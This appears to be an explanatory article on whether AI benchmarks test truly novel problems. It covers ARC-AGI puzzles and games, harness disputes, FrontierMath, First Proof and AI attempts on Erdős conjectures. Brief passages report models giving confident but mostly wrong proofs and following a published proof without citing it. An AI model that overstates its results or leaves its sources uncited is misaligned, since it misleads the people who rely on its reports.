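A saturated test can hide a weakness that later models overcome, as happened in competition mathematics. In 2025 the best models did very well on the AIME, but *Proof or Bluff?* found that they did poorly on Olympiad proofs. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic reports scores of 97.6% for Mythos Preview, 95.2% for GPT-5.4 and 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The contest took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, so the model can't have trained on the published solutions.

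Three AI models graded Mythos Preview's proofs, and two of them were Anthropic's own. But the final mark was the lowest that any judge gave, and the third judge, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. High AIME scores in 2025 were not evidence that models could write proofs, though progress on such contests did later extend to proofs. The later gains may owe a lot to training on proofs. Olympiad problems also have decades of published solutions, so even a near-perfect score on a new contest doesn't show how well the same models would do on a type of problem without that history.

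## Benchmarks made of invented puzzles and games

A test maker can invent a kind of task that nobody has practised, instead of using types of problem with decades of published solutions. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet presented the first version of ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argues that most benchmarks fail to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge or by giving it huge amounts of practice. A chess program can beat the world champion and still be unable to play draughts. Its skill reflects what its developers put in and doesn't show how it would cope with a task they hadn't foreseen.

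He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, which he calls the scope. The definition takes account of the system's priors (what it knows before it starts), its experience (how much practice it gets) and each task's generalization difficulty, which is roughly the share of the solution that the practice doesn't reveal. In simplified form, each task that a system masters adds

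generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems master a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The other needs experience of 2.8 and scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2, although both end up equally skilled. The full formula defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. No general method can find the shortest program, so people can use the formula to help design tests but not to score a real system.

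By this definition, a language model's training on trillions of words should lower its score. Nobody knows how to calculate by how much, so a test maker can only choose tasks that the training should do little to help with. The tasks also have to be new to the model's developers, who could otherwise prepare the model for them.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Whether or not we call that ability intelligence, testing how well systems learn unforeseen tasks would still help judge the claim that benchmark gains may not transfer to novel problems.

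### Grid puzzles with hidden rules

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. The puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and some basic geometry. This is a much simpler puzzle of the same type, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

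```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
2 0 0    2 0 0     0 0 4    0 0 4     0 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 →  0 2 0     0 0 0 →  0 4 0     0 0 0 →  ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 2     0 0 0    4 0 0     7 0 0    ? ? ?
```

In both examples, a diagonal line runs from the coloured corner to the opposite one, so the answer is a line of 7s from bottom left to top right. The rule "copy the colour one row down and one column towards the other side" also fits both examples, but it fails on the test because there is no row below the 7. The solver has to find a rule that covers a case that isn't in the examples. Each real puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve another.

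For years, AI systems did poorly on these puzzles. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private test puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest, the top score reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which the model is trained a little further on each puzzle's examples during the test. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on another hidden set, using a great deal of computation.

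ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but required more steps of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Verified scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. Claude Opus 5, released that July, scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

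### Practice on similar puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded and which now runs the benchmarks, doesn't accept these scores at face value. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could make the format familiar to a model. The model invents new puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the model then trains on the correct reasoning. After millions of puzzles, a private test puzzle is likely to resemble something in the training data. ARC Prize believes this has happened to both grid benchmarks, intentionally or not.

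In a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. But the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The model had evidently seen ARC-AGI material in training. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so any model trained on web data might have learned the colours, and the result doesn't show how many points this exposure added to the model's score.

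The 2025 contest provides stronger evidence that practice on similar puzzles raises scores. NVIDIA's team won with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a model of only 4 billion parameters that had trained on artificially generated puzzles and trained further during the test. Much larger general-purpose models had scored around 3% earlier that year, though their scores aren't strictly comparable with the contest's. Such a small model would be much weaker than those models at most other tasks.

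Keeping the test puzzles private offered little protection, because they came from the same distribution as the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that designers who want to test generalization must make the private tasks a different kind from any public examples.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games. Each screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures.

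In the public game ls20, for example, the player steers a small block around a map to a locked exit. The exit opens only when a symbol in the corner of the screen matches the one on the exit, and moving over certain tiles changes the corner symbol. Each move uses some of a limited supply of energy. A new player might start by pressing each key, then notice that the symbol changes after a particular tile, guess that the exit needs a matching symbol, and test the guess. Later levels combine these rules, so a player who passed the first level by luck will probably get stuck.

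Designers at an in-house studio wrote the games and had to avoid resemblance to existing video games and to each other's work. As a practical test, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. Taken literally, the test is lenient, because two games could share most of their ideas and still pass. If the shortest solution to each game has 200 lines, the pair fails only if a program of 200 lines or fewer solves both, so they would have to be almost the same game.

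ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses another 55 to test commercial models, which involves a small risk of leaks, and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and ARC Prize deliberately gave them different mechanics.

About ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and ARC Prize included it only if at least two of them completed every level. This is what the organisers mean when they say humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person may not be able to solve them all.

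### How efficiency becomes a score

A player's score depends on how many actions each level takes. If the human baseline is h actions and the AI system needs a, its score for the level is

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle numbers when an even number of people did. A system that needs ten times as many actions gets 1%, so blind searching earns very little. Time spent thinking doesn't count.

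Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 46.7%

A separate cap stops very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.

The squared penalty makes scores look low, but it can't explain the results at launch. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions, so a model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would still score 4%. All the leading models scored below 1%, which means they finished very few levels.

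OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would get about the same score, so a score of 48% doesn't necessarily mean failing half the games.

The measure also doesn't account for cost. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. The best run by a model so far cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games.

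### Scores from March to September 2026

At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best of its ten testers as the baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, which uses the median baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. Scores hardly moved during the spring. GPT-5.5 got 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 got 1.5%, by the account of Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. They then rose very quickly:

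| Date | Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

At the end of October, EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting Astra's two scores. Both come from the same model in the same month, so the difference is due to the setup.

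In the July results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both sets of grid puzzles, the older format, but only 7.8% on the games, the newer one. This gap seems to strongly support the claim that gains don't transfer to new formats, but OpenAI argued that the test had kept the model from remembering what it learned.

### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had a record of its moves and some short notes but not the plans behind them. It also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old messages instead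 of dropping them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, which are easier than the semi-private games on which Opus 5 had scored 30.16%, so the result didn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better. If the new settings had raised its score by the same proportion on the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 22%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply. He rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them clearly.

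ARC Prize had already seen that high scores with a custom harness can be weak evidence of broader ability. Before the launch, researchers who had access to only three of the public games built harnesses, which ARC Prize then tested on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

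These results are a reason to discount some later claims, such as the 99.95% score that Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports with Opus 5. *Schema* (2026) notes that outside researchers can test systems only on the 25 public games. The Strands Agents score therefore almost certainly comes from those games rather than the private ones.

For Astra, ARC Prize used both kinds of setup. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score at every level of reasoning effort:

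| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. OpenAI's explanation would account for this odd result. Private reasoning is lost after each move, but the harness can keep the visible reply, where a model without private reasoning has to write out its thoughts.

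TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's lowest score with the adapter is 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's earlier coverage had done.

But the adapter improves the model's memory without giving it knowledge of the games. People also remember their earlier reasoning when they play, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with them fairer. The adapter can't explain the whole rise, since the best score without it went from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

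The format in which a model receives the games may also have lowered the early scores. A model that receives a screen as 4,096 separate numbers may miss a shape that a person would see at once. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception limits scores more than planning does. In one run, its agent finished 143 of the 183 public levels and matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of those.

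*ARC-AGI-3* rejects trouble reading the grid as an explanation for the failures, because Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one game once it had the right strategy. But the Duke harness also let the model run code to extract information from its past screens, which may have helped it read them. Some of the failures at launch may therefore have come from misreading the grid, which would make them weaker evidence that models struggle with new rules.

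### New ability or a familiar format

In April 2026, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. But the paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how domain-specific overfitting could raise scores without such progress. A developer could generate many similar games and train a model on them, which would make the model better at the benchmark's games but at nothing else. ARC Prize can exclude custom harnesses from its main leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

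A contest in the summer of 2025 had shown that a specialised system could make some progress. The winner trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The system relied on informed trial and error rather than an understanding of the games. The games and conditions differed from those at launch, but the result showed that a small network could exploit something in the format.

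Opus 5 was the first leading model to attract this suspicion, because Anthropic developed it after the format became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, where it scored 43.4, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and a competing model, Kimi K3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

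Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result may be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 improved on Witness overall, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. A model that had learned only the ARC-AGI-3 format should have improved very little on Witness, so the results suggest that training on similar games and a broader ability both contributed.

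There is better evidence of a broader ability for Astra. It scored almost 100% on games deliberately given different mechanics from the published ones, so it can't have relied on memory of the public games. Its notes also show that it built up a description of each game as it played. In one game, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, its own shorthand for the order in which to move coloured parts. In a separate test where it could run code, it made tools and extended them as the task required, like the coding agents that built Brainfuck generators. In a maze game, for example, it started with a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols.

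Mazes and patrols are very common in video games. Human testers will have had some experience of them, but a model may have had the equivalent of many lifetimes of practice. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It may have worked out each game's rules very quickly, or guessed them from similar games in its training data.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes an estimate of the fewest actions a player who already knows the rules would need. Comparing Astra's play with that estimate could show how much it explored. If Astra barely explored even on levels whose rules could not be guessed from the screen, that would suggest it had seen similar games before.

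Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account the experience a model had before the test, but the score counts only the experience it gets during it. If one model had trained on a million similar games and another on none, the same score would mean very different levels of intelligence by his definition.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that the model is an AGI, mainly because the games leave out much of the complexity of the real world. They have a narrow format and fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the whole series, because it is built around one class of puzzle, may measure aptitude for those puzzles and not general intelligence.

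### Games that a language model writes

Human designers can write only so many games, so *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, OpenAI's o1. For $1,162, o1 wrote the rules of 1,000 two-player games and the programs to run them. The team then trained a computer opponent for each game by having it play against itself.

Only 126 games qualified for the benchmark. Each had a program that worked, usually finished within 100 moves, and allowed one version of the trained opponent to beat another more than 80% of the time. The language models played against the losing version, so they always faced an opponent that a stronger player could beat.

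Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the language models received the full rules and a list of legal moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 9.5% of its matches. o1 did best with 36.3%, but still lost most of its matches in games it had written itself. Inventing rules is evidently much easier than working out how to win under them, so even a fairly weak model can write tests that challenge it. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how today's models would do.

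Some of the games are less new than they look. The team used software for detecting plagiarism in code and found only moderate similarity between the games' programs. But games with different code can have the same winning strategy. In Isolation, two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and neither may claim a square next to one already claimed. The player who makes the last move wins. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves, a standard trick in books on mathematical games.

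The checks also changed the mix of games. Games about choosing and manipulating numbers made up 20.3% of the original 1,000 games and 36.7% of those that passed, while the share of combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. Verma and colleagues suspect that number games are the easiest to program and that winning conditions are harder to specify in combat games. Automatic checks can also narrow the range of a benchmark when its makers collect existing problems.

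### Whether generated games stay new

Verma and colleagues point out that a benchmark maker can generate new games whenever the old ones leak. But once the generator is public, a developer can also use it to make training games. The training and test games then come from the same distribution, as in a random split, so a high score shows only that the model can play the kinds of game the generator tends to produce. Olmo 3's gain on the unseen half of MuSR may likewise show only that the model can solve the kinds of mystery that MuSR's program tends to produce.

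The variety of the games matters more than their number. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 kinds of game, all equally often, and a developer trains a model on 10,000 games from it. The chance that a new test game is of a kind the model hasn't met is

(1 − 1/1,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

If the generator could produce 10 million kinds, the chance would be about 99.9%. A language model probably can't supply that much variety from a single prompt, because it tends to produce typical examples of what it is asked for. Better prompts or a stronger model might widen the range, but counting the games isn't enough to tell how many kinds there are.

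To get variety, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) based *AI GameStore* on games that people already play. They filtered 7,500 titles from two online stores down to 100 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions. Human players helped correct these versions and could propose variants with new rules. Each game took about 30 minutes to make, and the team keeps 90% of the games private.

The best of seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored 8.5% of the human median. That figure is a geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to very low scores. A model that reached 30% of the human score on 65 games and 1% on the other 35 would average only 9.1%. Even so, the models did far worse than people on most of the games.

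These games are copies of popular games that each have at least 10,000 reviews, so the models' training data probably included a lot of text about similar games. The models still did badly, most clearly on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game worked. So a model's failure at an invented game may come from a weakness that would also make it fail at a familiar one.

The variants that players propose could help separate the two causes. If a model plays the original game well but fails after one rule is added, while people can manage both versions, the new rule probably caused the failure. A developer who had seen many such variants could also train a model on them, so the new rule would have to be one that couldn't be predicted from earlier variants.

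## Benchmarks made of unpublished and unsolved problems

Experts run into new problems in their own work, so a test maker can ask them for some instead of inventing games. The simplest approach is to collect hard questions and keep the ones that current models get wrong. A stricter approach uses research problems that somebody has solved but not yet published. The strictest uses problems that nobody has solved, because no training data can contain the answer. Even so, the method that eventually solves the problem may be familiar.

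### Questions that current models get wrong

Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers asked for questions that leading models failed, has 2,500 questions from experts in many fields, according to *SCOPE* (2025). Of the 2,158 text-only questions that *ReThinker* (2026) counts, 45% are in mathematics, about 10% in computer science, and about 10% in biology and medicine. Roughly three-quarters ask for a short, exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice.

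Some of these questions are probably rare rather than novel, because the answer depends on a fact that only a few specialist papers mention.

The filter also guarantees that the first scores are low. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions. A model always answers 500 of them correctly, gets another 200 right half the time, and never gets the other 300, so it averages 60% over the whole pool. The test makers run it once and keep the questions it gets wrong, which are about 100 of the uncertain ones and all 300 it never gets. The model has just scored 0% on these 400 questions. If they run the unchanged model again, it will get about 50 right, or 12.5%. A different model that also averages 60% on the whole pool would score 60% on the filtered set if its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so the second model would score lower than that, but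 still well above zero.

*ReThinker* gives scores below 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 3, and about 25% for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Newer models have done better. Some of this rise only reverses the effect of the filter, and the low initial scores were weak evidence of how models would do on expert questions in general.

Questions with wrong answer keys also pass the filter more often than sound ones. If 50 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong key and the model can answer 80% of the other 950, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and practically all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. The actual share may be higher in some subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the exam, cites an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely to be wrong.

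### FrontierMath Tier 4

For FrontierMath, mathematicians write original problems and keep them unpublished. The first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Each problem has a definite answer, so the tester can check a model's answer against the author's.

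Models are allowed to search the web during the test because the problems aren't online, but the papers containing the relevant theory often are. When an author has solved a problem before setting it, the solution usually relies on existing theory, so the problem is novel mostly in how it combines known ideas.

When Tier 4 came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in one run and eight across two runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the technology outlet QbitAI. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

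The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. The corrections raised scores, but they can explain only part of the increase. The best model of July 2025 scored 5%, or two to three of the original 50 problems. Even if it could have solved the corrected versions of all 12 problems, it would have scored at most 15 out of 43, or 35%.

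Leaked answers can't explain much of Astra's 97.6% score either. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Seven problems were later removed, and Astra missed only one of the remaining 41. Even if all seven had been held-back problems, Astra must have solved at least 12 of the 13 that were left. This is strong evidence of progress on problems that were not in the training data.

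### First Proof

Most research mathematics ends in a proof, which a tester can't check against an answer key. In *First Proof* (2026), Mohammed Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians set ten problems that had come up in their own research. They had solved the problems but never published the solutions, which they posted online in encrypted form that February. Anyone could try the problems for a week before the solutions came out.

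The organisers didn't formally grade the entries. In their own trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but expert reviewers found only two correct, according to The Sociable. OpenAI tried an unreleased model with limited human supervision. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, OpenAI considered at least five of the ten attempts likely to be correct and accepted that another it had been confident about was wrong.

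The organisers ran the tests themselves for the next ten problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the screening. Contributors gave their candidate problems to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and other models, with a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The organisers dropped two candidates because the answer followed quickly from a published result. So this test also has a model-failure filter, but the organisers used it mainly to look for close precedents.

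They then tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams. About 30 mathematicians graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and each solution had two or three referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. On two others, the best attempt needed major revisions, and on the last, a geometry problem, no system made substantial progress.

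The results varied with how much related work existed. One problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently settled an old question about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining its ends. He proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he allowed the surface to stretch in certain ways, so nobody could simply apply his theorem. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could adapt it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by following his published proof. Two of them didn't cite it, though one of those two reused his terminology and labels.

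This problem wasn't novel, because it could be solved by adapting one known proof. It was still a research problem, and no text search would have matched it to that proof. The systems had to recognise the connection and extend the argument to a different kind of map.

On another problem, about random processes, one system found a correct proof that impressed the referees and differed from the human proof, which had taken the contributors four to five weeks. On a problem about probabilities, one system's partial answer included a family of cases that the referees thought was new, but it lacked the link to a known conjecture that the contributors considered their main idea. The referees often found that solutions covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest steps only briefly.

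In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao calls First Proof an independent assessment on "genuinely novel mathematics". This slightly overstates the novelty of at least one item, the Möbius problem. Abouzaid and colleagues planned a third set of problems for August to October 2026.

### Problems that nobody has solved

In FrontierMath: Open Problems, a model has to find an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can check. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem and adds a solution to the main chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the 50 problems have no solution of the required form. Most open questions in mathematics don't fit this format, because they require a proof of a general statement.

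FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, tests whether models can prove or disprove 68 open conjectures (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The conjectures come from the many hundreds of problems posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues these problems, and in August 2026 it listed 652 as open. For the benchmark, he chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The model must also write its proof or disproof in Lean, and a program then checks every step.

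Checking proofs in Lean removes the need for referees and a known answer, but the model has to do extra work. A proof that OpenAI published in May 2026 took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives this example as a limitation of the test.

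Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with bigger budgets and different settings, which raised its total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
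| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 goes back to 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

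Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, so those two results weren't luck. Chance could still easily produce a difference of two successes to none between models, since a model with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 68 about one time in 16. We don't know how the other models would have done with more attempts.

The low scores are also partly due to selection. Bloom didn't test the problems on models first, but people had been trying to solve Erdős problems with AI systems all year, so the easier ones had already been solved when he made his choice.

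As of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. Those from OpenAI don't count towards any model's score, because OpenAI didn't work under the benchmark's limits.

### Conjectures chosen at random

Bloom picked problems he expected to be hard. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead took 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. They tried GPT-5.6 Sol first, then gave the unresolved conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The later models could read the earlier attempts.

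| Model | Conjectures attempted | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% |

No expert has checked these proposed solutions. Another copy of the same model reviewed each one and accepted 84%, but it could easily miss the same errors the first copy missed.

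The table also gives a real example of the filter. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed answers to 41% of a random sample of conjectures and left 118 unresolved. It would have scored 0% on a benchmark built from those 118. The two later models proposed answers to 43 of them, or 36%.

Many of the answers needed few new ideas. The reviewing model classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. One was a graph with a single vertex. In cases like that, whoever posed the conjecture had probably just forgotten to exclude a trivial case. Later papers had already settled nine of the conjectures that the models proved, though the models' proofs of three of them included an independent argument. But in the last round, the reviewer classified five of the six counterexamples as needing a choice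 that wasn't obvious.

A problem can be open because generations of mathematicians have failed to solve it, or because its author stated it last month and nobody has tried. The models proposed answers to more than 60% of the random conjectures, but only one model solved any of Bloom's, and it solved only 3% of them. The need to write proofs in Lean accounts for some of this difference, but the choice of problems probably accounts for much more.

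### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI companies also announce solutions to unsolved problems outside any fixed test. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open because he hadn't seen a solution, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since the model had only found existing papers that solved them (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

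Later claims have been much stronger. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presented ten results obtained with Astra. Bloom called them "big news". But Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had at first said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

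On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. A Lean proof leaves very little doubt that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Bloom had done this in advance for the Erdős conjectures that Epoch AI had formalised itself. Manuscripts without a Lean proof need human referees. At First Proof's rate of two or three referees per solution, 100 manuscripts would need 200 to 300 reports.

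These releases also don't include a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Willison (2026) made the same point about the August results, because OpenAI had given a cost for each solution but not the number of problems it had spent money on without solving. A company that solved 700 problems might have tried 1,000, a success rate of 70%, or 50,000, a rate of about 1.4%. Either result would be remarkable, but a mathematician with one particular problem would have a much better chance of getting it solved at the higher rate.

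### New problems and known methods

A solution to an open problem may contain no new idea. Bloom has criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark because many of the ones that AI systems solved were obscure and required only small changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the one that OpenAI settled in May 2026. He chose the 68 problems so that solving one would probably require important new ideas.

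Astra's proof of problem 548 is a useful example because it is short. The problem is the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, which is about graphs. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that if a graph has n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges, it contains every tree with k vertices. For example, a graph with 10 vertices and 11 edges must contain every tree with four vertices.

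The proof counts one thing in two ways. Put the n vertices in some order, and choose a later vertex that has an edge to the one in first place. If the graph has m edges, the number of ways to do this is exactly

2m × (n − 1)!

because each edge can supply the first vertex in two ways, and the other n − 1 vertices can go in any order. Astra then showed by induction that if a particular tree with k vertices is missing from the graph, the same number is at most

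(k − 2) × n!

Together these give 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must therefore contain the tree.

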